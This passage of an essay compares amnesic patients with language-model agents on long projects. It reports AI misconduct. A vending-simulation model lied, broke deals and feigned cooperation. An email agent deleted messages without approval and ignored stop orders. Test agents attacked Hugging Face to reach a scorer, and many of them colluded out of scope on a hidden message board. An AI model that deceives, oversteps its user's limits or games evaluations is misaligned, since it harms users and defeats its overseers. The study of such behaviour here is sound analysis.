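Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, measures persistence with *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Each run covers a simulated year and many millions of tokens. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is the average of five runs.

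*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the original 2025 version of the test, even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens.

The latest results come from a competitive version, so they aren't comparable with scores from models that run a business alone. In July 2026 Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 run rival vending machines on a simulated busy San Francisco street. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than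 its rivals, and lied to suppliers.

Opus 5 reportedly pretended to cooperate while secretly lowering its prices, so it doesn't seem to have broken the agreement because it forgot making it, as a shopkeeper with amnesia might. DeChant warned that records of past events would make it easier for agents to deceive others over long periods. This test is consistent with that warning, although it is unclear from the published accounts whether Opus 5 used stored records to keep its deception consistent.

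Andon Labs supplied the goal of making money, and Opus 5 evidently pursued it for the whole simulated year. It's much harder to say what kept it going, because even with poor notes, a new session could learn a lot from the state of the business, such as an empty machine or a low bank balance. Comparing models in the same market mostly shows differences in their weights, if they had the same instructions and tools. It doesn't show how any of them would have done without its notes.

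Project Vend, a related project that Andon Labs ran with Anthropic in a real shop, has the same limitation. A model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, but at first it failed to make a profit because of its mistakes and the discounts customers talked it into. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the business improved in a second phase. By then the project had introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles for agents all together, so nobody can say which of them helped.

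### How a summary can lose an instruction

Compaction replaces a session's text with a summary when the context window is nearly full, so the agent doesn't decide when this note is written. In Claude Code, Anthropic has the model keep design decisions, unsolved bugs and details of the code, and discard repetitive output. The new window also includes the agent's five most recently used files.

Choosing what to keep is difficult. Anthropic warns that an overly aggressive summary can drop subtle details whose importance becomes clear only later. An instruction not to do something is particularly easy to lose, because obeying it leaves no trace in a record of the work. A new session can learn a lot about its task from a list of 300 sorted emails, but not that the owner wanted to approve each deletion.

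Losses also build up, because each summary replaces the one before. If each compaction has a 95% chance of preserving an instruction, the chance that the instruction survives ten compactions is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and after 20 it is about 36%. Once a summary has dropped the instruction, later ones have nothing to restore it from. If the software instead inserts the original wording into every new window, the instruction survives any number of compactions. Shyamal Anadkat, who used to work at OpenAI, made a similar point about errors in general, telling Goldman (2026) in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that a system that gets 95% of individual steps right becomes chaotic over 20 steps.

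In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported an incident of this kind. She used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort her email. In a post that Willison reproduced, she says she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. She says the summary had lost her instruction.

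According to Willison's page, Yue's screenshots include a command to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what the agent was doing. At 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut the agent down there.

Outlets disagree about how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman, writing in Fortune, says it deleted Yue's entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) refers only to an attempt to delete emails. All three rely on Yue's own posts. The command in the screenshot lists exceptions, so it fits the smaller figure better than the claim about the entire inbox.

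The same kind of instruction worked in the test inbox, where there was apparently no compaction, and failed in the real one, where there was. This supports Yue's explanation, but the comparison is rough because the real inbox was also much bigger. A leftover instruction in the agent's files may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find. She thought she might have missed one and hadn't worked out what happened.

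A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, since those messages were new. It's unclear from her account whether the agent received them only after finishing a series of commands, or received them and carried on, as the Replit agent did when it deleted a database against orders.

In a sense, the agent kept a goal after the compaction, since it was still clearing out the inbox and adapted its commands to what was left. Yue had given it the task, but she had asked for suggestions, so the version that survived was not the one she gave. A summary that lost everything would have been safer, because the agent would have had no reason to touch her email.

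Afterwards the agent apologised and, according to Windows Central, said it had written a hard rule into its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. The rule will help only if the software includes it in the model's context every time and the model follows it. Software that blocked deletions until Yue pressed a button would work even if the model never saw the rule or didn't follow it.

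### Drift from the assigned goal

An agent can also abandon its goal while the instruction is still in the context window. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this in a simulated investment fund. They assigned an agent one goal, such as keeping its portfolio's carbon emissions low, then sent it news and emails urging it towards profit. They scored drift by comparing its purchases with those of an agent under no pressure. If the unpressured agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks and the pressured one put in 60%, the drift score was 0.2.

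All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and the pressure was in the opposite direction. The drift nearly disappeared when the researchers added sentences telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other.

Agents had more trouble returning to a goal after a detour. In another test, the agent was instructed to pursue profit for a while and then go back to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a detour of only 16 trading quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, though after the longest detours it was slightly too slow to sell the profitable stocks it already held. All the models were better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones.

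When Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift went away, so distance from the original instruction was not its main cause. When they filled the record with examples of the agent answering in nonsense, drift rose. They suggest that the models were imitating the pattern of earlier responses, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. The instruction was in the context window throughout, so forgetting can't explain the drift. A fresh context might reduce drift by removing the pattern, but they did not test that.

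Menon and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the original pressure, these showed practically no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each new model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, and gave it GPT-4o mini's full record along with the original goal.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the older agent's drift. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder test that combined the handover with a 32-quarter detour, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put each new quarter's money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited.

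In one comparison, GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly when the prompt stated that the agent must use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. Without that line it did not, even though the record and the weights were the same. Some of the apparent drift may therefore be a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction.

A model's own record can also mislead it. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the original prompt to demand low emissions. The standard versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept seeking profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Someone who changes an agent's goal partway through a project may therefore need to change its notes too.

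The results depend heavily on the task. When the agents sorted patients in a simulated emergency room, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The models are older than Claude Opus 5, the model in the vending test, so newer ones may do better. The agents also received complete transcripts, which contain many more examples to imitate than a short progress file does.

A short file could still pass on a mistake. Anthropic's coding agents have some protection because each session starts by testing the app, and a broken chat window is easy to notice. A portfolio of profitable stocks doesn't look broken, so a new session can discover the mistake only by comparing what it inherited with the goal it was given.

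## How the memory of language models differs from that of patients

An agent that takes over a portfolio of the wrong stocks is in a position similar to Angie's, since every morning she took over from an earlier self whose reasoning she could not recall. Whether her success is evidence about what the agent can do depends on how similar the two kinds of memory are. The inference from patients to models is stronger when the model has more of what a person relying on notes needs, and weaker when the patient relied on something the model lacks.

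### The closest match

H.M.'s memory resembled a language model's in some ways. According to *The Nature of Amnesia*, he had normal general knowledge of the world before his operation but could not recall episodes from his own life in that period. A language model also has a large stock of facts that stops at a certain date. Researchers disagree about how typical H.M. was. In *Detailed recollection of remote autobiographical memory*, Kirwan, Bayley and colleagues used an interview that draws out 50 or more details per memory. Their patients did badly on recent events but could still describe distant ones in detail.

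K.C. is closer to a language model, because he had no episodic memories at all but still knew many facts. But both men had learned their facts with a working hippocampus and had once remembered events, whereas a model never had that stage. After training, it can state what an encyclopedia article contains but shows no sign of remembering reading it. It may even recite a passage word for word, but that is different from remembering an encounter with it.

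The patients who come closest to language models have developmental amnesia, which results from damage to the hippocampus at birth or in childhood. *Differential effects of early hippocampal pathology on episodic and semantic memory* (Vargha-Khadem, Gadian and colleagues, 1997) describes three of them, one injured at birth, one by age four and one by age nine. All three had pronounced amnesia for everyday events, yet they attended mainstream schools, and their language, literacy and factual knowledge were average or slightly below. *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia* (Elward and Vargha-Khadem, 2018) discusses a later group of 18 patients. Their average IQ was 95, but their average memory score was 61, compared with 108 for healthy people of similar background.

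The best-known of these patients is Jon, whose hippocampi are about half the normal size. On his way to the London laboratory that studies him, he once climbed 171 steps because the lift at the underground station was out of order. When he arrived, he said he had taken the lift. The researchers asked how he knew, and he replied, "I always take the lift!" Jon had learned what he usually does without remembering the individual occasions. Similarly, a language model learns how weddings usually go from a great many descriptions but can't recall the individual descriptions.

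Melissa Duff and Neal Cohen, who both studied Angie, doubt that people with developmental amnesia, such as Jon, learn facts normally. In *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus*, Duff, Covington and colleagues (2020) argue that learning facts depends on the hippocampus too. They point out that the usual tests are unequal, because a memory test covers what someone learned in the last hour, while a vocabulary test covers words they have met all their lives. In the laboratory, people with developmental amnesia learn new facts slowly. Jon could recall only half of a set of facts after six attempts, while healthy people reliably recalled theirs after three.

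This criticism is fair, but it hardly weakens the comparison with a model. Training is also slow, and a fact generally has to appear many times in the training data before a model can state it reliably.

A language model resembles Jon only until its training ends, because he keeps up with the news and a deployed model does not. After that, H.M. is a better comparison. When researchers tried to teach him eight unfamiliar words, such as "quotidian", he had not learned any of them after 20 trials, while healthy people needed about seven trials to learn them all. No patient has had a history like the model's, which resembles growing up like Jon and then becoming like H.M. on the last day of training.

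The match with Jon strengthens the idea that a system can have rich knowledge without remembering episodes. But people with developmental amnesia, like Jon, give less reason than Angie does to expect independence. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that young people with the condition depend heavily on relatives and teachers and can't become as independent as others their age. Jon found work as a gardener's assistant, although his memory makes working difficult, according to *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology*. Outcomes vary, since H.C., who also has developmental amnesia, finished a year of college. This evidence suggests that a model would know a lot but still need a person or software to keep its records.

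### How much fits into one session

H.M. could hold six digits until something distracted him. OpenAI's developer documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens for the model, which was released in September 2026. Up to 922,000 of those tokens can be input. At about three-quarters of an English word per token, that is nearly 700,000 words, more than *War and Peace*. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* both give one million tokens for rival companies' models released in November.

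A large context window is useful only if the model can find things in it. In one common test, the model must retrieve a particular passage from a long text that contains eight similar ones. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists scores that Anthropic released in early 2026 for inputs of a million tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6%, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. Willison reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's own eight-passage test for texts of 512,000 to a million tokens. The companies ran these tests themselves, and perhaps not in the same way, but the improvement is probably real.

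Reasoning about the text is harder than finding a passage in it, though scores for this are also high. Google reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2% on GraphWalks, which tests reasoning over 256,000 to a million tokens. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra*, a vendor's page that compiles other people's results, lists 81% for Astra on a different test of this kind. But the tests specify what the model should look for, whereas an agent halfway through a project has to notice for itself that a sentence from half a million tokens ago applies to what it is about to do. Many of the investment agents drifted even though their instructions were in the context window throughout.

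An older experiment suggests that a model can lose track of its text somewhat as people do. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave a small model called GPT-J lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar" and later tested whether it could complete them. Like people, it did best on facts near the beginning and end of the list. Repeating "Humpty Dumpty" between the list and the test lowered its accuracy slowly, but ten new facts lowered it much more, especially if they concerned the same people. Distraction also made H.M. forget the number, but he lost it for good, whereas the sentence about Paul remains in the context window, where a better model, or the same model with a reminder to check, could still use it.

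A long span strengthens the inference because it means fewer handovers at which something can be lost. Suppose a project takes five million tokens. With a window of 100,000 tokens, it needs at least 50 sessions and so 49 handovers. With a window of a million, it needs five sessions and four handovers. If an instruction again has a 95% chance of surviving each handover, it reaches the last session about 8% of the time with the smaller window and about 81% with the larger one.

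Developers are also trying to reduce how much context is lost in these handovers. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new way for Codex, the company's coding agent, to preserve and retrieve context when the context window fills. Earlier models relied on compaction for this.

### The secret word in Hangman

Even within a session, a model can lack a patient's ability to remember something without saying it. H.M. could keep a number to himself for as long as he rehearsed it. Many models also reason privately in text before they answer, but a standard chat interface discards this reasoning after each reply. Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues (2026) worked out what a model can't do as a result in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*.

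In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and draws a blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in any that occur in the word. A model playing host may choose a word in its private reasoning, but that reasoning is gone by the next turn, and the context window contains only the blanks and the guesses.

Baldelli and colleagues consider any system whose reply depends only on the visible conversation, H, and the player's latest message, x. The reply may be random, but H and x determine the probabilities. A good host has to meet two conditions:

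- secrecy, meaning that at least two words still fit H until the rules of the game settle which it is;
- consistency, meaning that every reply is the one the rules require for a single fixed word.

The paper proves that no such system can guarantee both. Suppose the board shows _ A _ E, so that CAKE and LANE both fit, and the player guesses K. The host must fill in the third letter if the word is CAKE, and reply that there is no K if it is LANE. But H and x are the same in both cases, so the system will give the same reply, or choose among replies with the same probabilities, whichever word it picked earlier. Since the two words require different replies, it can't be sure of giving the right one in both cases, even if it chooses at random. The system could write its word into the conversation, but then the word would no longer be secret.

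The theorem rules out only making a free choice in private and then sticking to it. A model whose weights always led it to pick JAZZ could still play perfectly, because the word would be in the weights, and only someone who played twice would notice. A model could also choose each reply so that at least one word still fitted, as a cheating human host might, and no player could prove that it had not chosen a word.

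Asking for the word at the end wouldn't expose that kind of cheating, so Baldelli and colleagues used a method that couldn't be used on a person. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the clues, and one was the word the model had revealed. The model passed if it confirmed that word and no other. They ran 50 games for each combination of model and memory.

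| Percentage of Hangman games passed | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chat | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Keeps all its private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Private note, which the model rewrites when it chooses | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Private note, which software makes it rewrite every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

Four existing memory systems did no better than standard chat, with scores of 0% to 14%. They store and retrieve what appears in the conversation, and the secret word never appeared there. Results were more mixed in a second task, where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. One memory system passed half the time with GPT-OSS 120B, but Qwen3 32B did badly with every kind of memory, partly because it tended to reveal the illness.

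The two rows for private notes are the most useful for comparison with patients. Qwen3 32B passed 92% of games when software made it rewrite its note every turn, but only 12% when rewriting was optional. It could evidently use a note but did not reliably keep one. Angie also needed to write things down before the next interruption, and she did so by habit.

These were game-like tasks with open models from 2025, and the limitation comes from the interface rather than from language models as such. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the default software for ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. That software also used compaction for long conversations, so preserving the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

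Losing private reasoning weakens the inference for any plan that a model forms and doesn't write down. Someone with amnesia can decide to raise an awkward subject in a few minutes and, if nothing distracts her, still intend to when the time comes. A model that loses its reasoning between replies can do this only if its earlier replies reveal the plan. Keeping private notes between replies would fix this and add little text, since the notes were usually under 100 tokens long, but it would make oversight harder. Baldelli and colleagues warn that neither the user nor the provider can easily examine the thoughts in a private workspace, so developers who follow DeChant's advice to keep agents' memories readable would need to monitor it.

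### Learning during use

H.M. and E.P. learned habits without knowing it, and other patients stayed sad after forgetting the film that had upset them. A model with frozen weights retains no such effects from one session to the next.

Patients can also learn a good deal from other people. Duff and colleagues describe a game in which four patients with hippocampal amnesia each sat opposite a friend or spouse, with a low barrier between them. The patient described abstract black figures so the partner could put matching cards in the same order. Over repeated rounds, the patients settled on short names, such as "siesta man" for a figure that looked like someone lying against a tree. They got faster at the same rate as healthy people, and one still benefited two years later. When the partners chose the names instead, the patients learned little, probably because the names seemed arbitrary.

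A model and a user could develop such names within one session, but the next session would start without them unless the application supplied the old text. Patients whose success depended on gradual learning are therefore weaker evidence about what models can do. The difference matters less for Angie's habit of opening her calendar, because software can give a model its notes every time. The larger problem is the many small adjustments that people make without noticing and so never write down, such as how much detail they give a particular colleague.

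Researchers have tried to build models that change as they are used. Liang and colleagues describe MEMORYLLM, which has a fixed-size pool of memory inside the model, stored as numbers instead of text, so the design has to balance new knowledge against old. Ordinary retraining is expensive and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old knowledge as it learns new material. Patients with medial temporal damage have roughly the opposite problem, since they keep old knowledge and struggle to add to it. Other systems leave the model's weights unchanged. In Reflexion, for example, an agent reflects on its mistakes and stores the lessons as text, much as Karpathy proposed.

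A model that learned in use would be more like Jon than H.M., and patients' habits would be better evidence about it. But it would no longer be stateless, so its success with a long project wouldn't show that a stateless system could do the same. It would also be harder to correct, because a bad habit in the weights is much more difficult to find than a bad lesson in a notes file, which a developer can read and delete.

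### Knowing about one's own forgetting

Angie wrote so much down because she knew what she would forget. Patients vary widely in this awareness. Johnson insisted that her memory was pretty good, while Elward and Vargha-Khadem report that people with developmental amnesia became upset when they couldn't recall videos they had seen.

A model can have accurate general knowledge of its own forgetting. Its training text presumably includes explanations of how chatbots work, and an application can include a notice in every session that the text will disappear. But the model may not apply that knowledge. Baldelli and colleagues observe that models rarely disclose in advance that they can't host Hangman without private memory, which the researchers attribute to training that rewards bluffing over admitting ignorance. A model may therefore explain statelessness correctly and then agree to keep a secret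 that it is about to lose.

Familiarity also gives patients some help. H.M. could recognise complex pictures six months after he first saw them, although he didn't recollect seeing them. A notebook may feel familiar to its owner in the same way. When a model writes a file, it leaves no such trace for a later session to use, which weakens the inference.

### Invented accounts of the past

People often call it confabulation when chatbots invent things, as Natangelo did when he compared them with Korsakoff patients. The case of a boy known as CJ is a closer parallel. Brain tumours and their treatment, from the age of 11, left him with severe episodic amnesia but good general knowledge. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* (Pauly-Takacs and Moulin, 2025) describes how, at 15, he learned 12 abbreviations, such as NCP for National Car Parks, over three weekly sessions. His 11-year-old sister learned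 them much faster, but five years later she knew three and he still knew nine.

The siblings also differed in what they could report about the lessons. The sister remembered being taught even the abbreviations she had forgotten. CJ rarely named the lessons as his source. He said he knew NCP from going to the car park and had known it for nine years. He said he knew IMF from watching the quiz show *The Weakest Link*. His answers changed from one session to the next. After five years he credited half the abbreviations to Moulin, who had never attended a lesson.

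CJ apparently worked out where a person would probably learn such a thing and reported that as his own history. Jon did much the same with the lift. Similarly, a model that has to account for an earlier session without any text from it can only generate what a session of that kind would typically have contained.

When a standard chat model revealed its "secret" word in Hangman, it had no record of choosing that word. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several incompatible words, while the smaller GPT-OSS 20B tended to deny them all, including the one it had revealed. However, the researchers had told the models to answer only yes or no, so a model could not reply that it had never kept a word. The questions put to CJ also assumed that he could name a source. In both cases, the questions helped produce the invented answers. Hangman also tests only earlier turns in one conversation, so it is indirect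 evidence about how models describe whole sessions they no longer have.

The causes may also be different. CJ had widespread brain damage as well as amnesia. A model makes things up even about subjects unrelated to its own past, as ChatGPT did with its proof about prime numbers. Liang and colleagues attribute such errors to weights storing knowledge as probabilities rather than exact records.

On a long project, the cause of a memory failure matters less than its effect, which is much the same in patients and models. When asked whether the tests passed yesterday, either may confidently describe what usually happens. This similarity strengthens the inference from patients' failures to models' and suggests the same precaution for both. The session that did the work should record the result at the time, and a later session that finds no record should run the tests again.

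## Differences in motive, character and number

Even if a language model's memory worked exactly like Angie's, the two would differ in other ways that matter for a long project. Angie gets hungry and tired whether or not anyone gives her a task. Her character formed over the 29 years before the crash. There is only one of her, and nobody has the right to rewrite her calendar without telling her.

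### What gets a session started

A patient has bodily needs that give her reasons to act, whatever her notes say. If she loses her diary, she will still go looking for food within hours, and her hunger will usually grow until she eats. A language model computes nothing until a program sends it text. Between sessions, it has no running process in which a need could build up.

The contrast is less sharp when software restarts an agent on a schedule. Suppose a shopkeeper has a program open a fresh session every hour, with an instruction to read the stock records and reorder whatever is low. The agent then places orders at three in the morning, when nobody has asked it to. The shopkeeper could also replace the timer with a trigger that starts a session only when fewer than ten bottles of milk are left. The trigger is more like hunger than the timer is, because a shortage sets it off and a delivery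 ends it.

Even so, the shopkeeper, not the AI, loses money when the milk runs out, whereas a hungry patient is looking after herself. The timer is also a separate part that can fail. If it stops, no session will start, so the AI can't notice the problem, but a patient whose alarm clock breaks will still wake up eventually.

Lacking a body is less of a handicap for finishing a long project than it sounds. Hunger could not have helped Angie remember that Paul owed her three passages, and exhaustion made her job harder. K.C. had all the usual bodily needs and still rarely started even a conversation. So Angie's success is weak evidence that a model would start work by itself, but a timer can easily start it.

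Once started, an agent may also take on aims that nobody gave it. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given one often looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. About 700 agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, helped to investigate the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) classifies the motives of 100 agents that joined when recruitment peaked, based on their written reasoning. Each agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted access to the test's automatic scorer or information about it, 44 were exploring opportunistically, and 21 wanted to help other agents. AI systems did the classifying, and the investigators had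 no time to check it in detail.

OpenAI had not asked for the attack, and many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. But most of their new aims came from trying to pass the test they had been assigned. A model may need someone to start it, but that person doesn't fully control what it does next.

### Measuring a model's character

A patient's character comes from her life before the injury, although the injury can change it, as K.C.'s did, whereas a model's character comes from training. Once the model has learned to continue text of all kinds, its developer trains it further to respond as one particular character, a helpful AI assistant.

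Researchers can measure this character by examining the model's internal computations as well as by asking it questions. While a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to turn these into a "persona vector" for a trait such as rudeness. Researchers average the activations over answers that show the trait, do the same for answers that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. They can then monitor the trait by checking how far new activations point along the vector, or suppress it by subtracting some of the vector from them.

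Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method on three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five prompts for each role. In all three models, the roles differed most in how much they resembled the default assistant. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations for the default assistant minus the average for the other roles.

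The axis seems to exist before a developer trains the model to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues pushed two models without this training towards the assistant end, the models completed phrases such as "My job is to" with more supportive occupations, like therapist and consultant. The assistant's character therefore seems to draw on descriptions of helpful people, none of whom was the assistant. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that developers leave this character underspecified, so patterns from the training text fill the gaps.

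Lu and colleagues tested whether the character lasts by having other AI systems play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. The models stayed close to their default character while helping with code or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

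Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message, not on where the model was before. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The drift was therefore not much like a mood that builds up, though the conversation so far does affect what the user writes.

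The amnesic patients who watched sad films were still sad half an hour later, whereas a model that has drifted during a distressing conversation should be close to its default again when a fresh session opens with a request to fix some code. Lu and colleagues did not test fresh sessions, but if this is right, statelessness makes a model's character steadier, which matters for long projects.

They also found a way to limit drift within a session, by setting a minimum position on the axis. The software changes the activations h according to the rule

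h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1, h·v is the present position along it, and τ is the minimum. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 2, the min term is −3, so the rule adds three units of v and brings the position up to 5. If the position is already 7, the min term is 0 and nothing changes. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to prompts that assigned a harmful role by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. No clinician can hold a patient's character in place like this.

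Lu and colleagues say training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. But 15 turns is short compared with the thousands of steps that some agents take, and these models are smaller than the ones companies use for such work. The axis also doesn't measure goals, so an agent could drift from pursuing low emissions to pursuing profit, as some of the investment agents did, while still sounding like a good assistant throughout.

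### Whether that is stable enough

Perrier and Bennett hold that an agent persists only if an observer can recognise it from one run to the next. They think humans meet this standard because each person has one body and a unified mind.

Models meet this standard when their circumstances stay the same. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that personality scores hardly varied over five trials under neutral conditions, but changed when the researchers described a location or an event. In the agent system AutoGen, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points on the benchmark's scale for several locations, compared with about 4 to 6 in another system, CAMEL. A person may also be less conscientious at a party than at work, but an agent that became much less careful because a document mentioned a different place would be a poor choice for a long project.

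Assigned characters show the same mixture of stability and sensitivity. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD traits in separate conversations. Variation between conversations under identical conditions made up only about 7% of the total variation in scores. However, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) found that models answering multiple-choice questions in an assigned character were highly sensitive to prompt wording, sometimes enough to reverse a study's conclusions. Long conversations can also weaken a character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a 2024 study in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

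In *Stable Personas*, the choice of model accounted for less than 3% of the variation. The character depended mostly on the written description, and different models could play it with about equal consistency. This fits Perrier and Bennett's view that persistence comes from text someone supplies. But relying on supplied text is less damaging than they suggest, because Angie's projects also persisted through text, and software can supply the same description every time.

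A developer can also replace the model halfway through a project. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that an update can change how a model responds to identical prompts. In one case, GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the Big Five Inventory stayed stable for about four months and across two versions, but prompts that assigned it a different character could still shift them. Human traits stay highly consistent over months and years and through many changes of circumstance.

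So a model's character is steady mainly when its circumstances are. This weakens the inference from patients to models most for a chatbot that keeps someone company through a bereavement, and least for a coding agent, whose sessions all begin with the same instructions and the same sort of work. Perrier and Bennett also doubt that anyone can reliably identify agency in a model's activations. Lu and colleagues' results show that activations can reveal something about character, though they don't refute that doubt about agency. In Qwen, a reply's position on the axis correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with how often the model gave harmful answers on the next turn.

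### Many sessions at once

Recognising a model's character doesn't help an observer tell its sessions apart, because they all use the same weights. Even a single conversation may not run as one continuous process. Popular chatbots run on many servers with identical copies of the model, and software sends each message to whichever server is available. One server may produce the first reply and another the second, while both also handle requests from other users. The second server can continue the conversation because it receives the earlier text along with the new message.

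Picturing a single speaker waiting for the user to reply is therefore misleading, but this doesn't rule out a single agent. If someone ran an exact simulation of a woman's brain and moved it to a new computer every minute, her friends would notice no difference and might reasonably call her one person.

Copies that run simultaneously have less of a parallel in a patient's life. Angie on Tuesday takes over from Angie on Monday, so two Angies never use the folder at once. If two sessions of a coding agent open the same feature list at the same time, both may choose the same unfinished feature and build it in incompatible ways. A file that records only completed work can't prevent this. Each session has to mark a feature as taken before starting, and some rule has to release the feature if that session crashes.

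The agents in METR's investigation invented rules of this kind. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They named owners for shared work and used words such as "hold" and "veto". When the owner of one shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared, another agent hesitated to replace it because only the owner was supposed to write to it. The agent announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded a replacement, and the owner later thanked it. The system worked less well when another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan before going ahead.

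One handover resembles a patient's reliance on notes. The agent that had started the message board met a newer agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. It called the newcomer an "exact duplicate" and sent its notes so that the newcomer could take over the research. After reading them, the newcomer decided not to repeat a check that its "predecessor" had already done. It later assigned work to many other agents, and nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received assignments traceable to it.

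Some agents also faced a kind of amnesia, because their computers sometimes reset and returned them to an earlier state. Messages on the board survived the resets, and METR reports that agents seem to have started saving copies of their notes there for that reason.

The agents shared a purpose to a surprising degree. Some risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments whose results might help the "collective". One still had a very large budget left, but judged its own prospects to be poor and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." METR did not notice agents free-riding, although they preferred work that would help with their own tasks. One agent withdrew from an experiment it had proposed because the risk to its own result was too high.

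Identical weights may explain some of this cooperation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and the main model was an internal OpenAI one. METR suggests that agents could understand one another's very terse messages because they were copies of the same or similar models. Two agents also independently thought of a personal mailbox, about five hours apart.

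But the agents also had similar tasks, and many faced the same obstacle. Strangers locked in a building might also cooperate to get out. The investigation can't separate the effects of shared weights from those of a shared problem, and it studied only the minority of agents that had found the message board. The copies also didn't always agree. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious, while others recognised that it was out of scope and joined anyway.

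People with amnesia don't have copies of themselves, so evidence from amnesia can't settle how copies of an AI will cooperate. Copies could make notes more reliable. If each session has a one-in-ten chance of misreading a note, and the errors are independent, a majority of three sessions will be wrong 2.8% of the time. But sessions with the same weights may misread a note for the same reason. If they always made the same mistakes, the majority would be wrong as often as a single session, and their agreement would make the mistake harder to notice.

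### Who controls the notes

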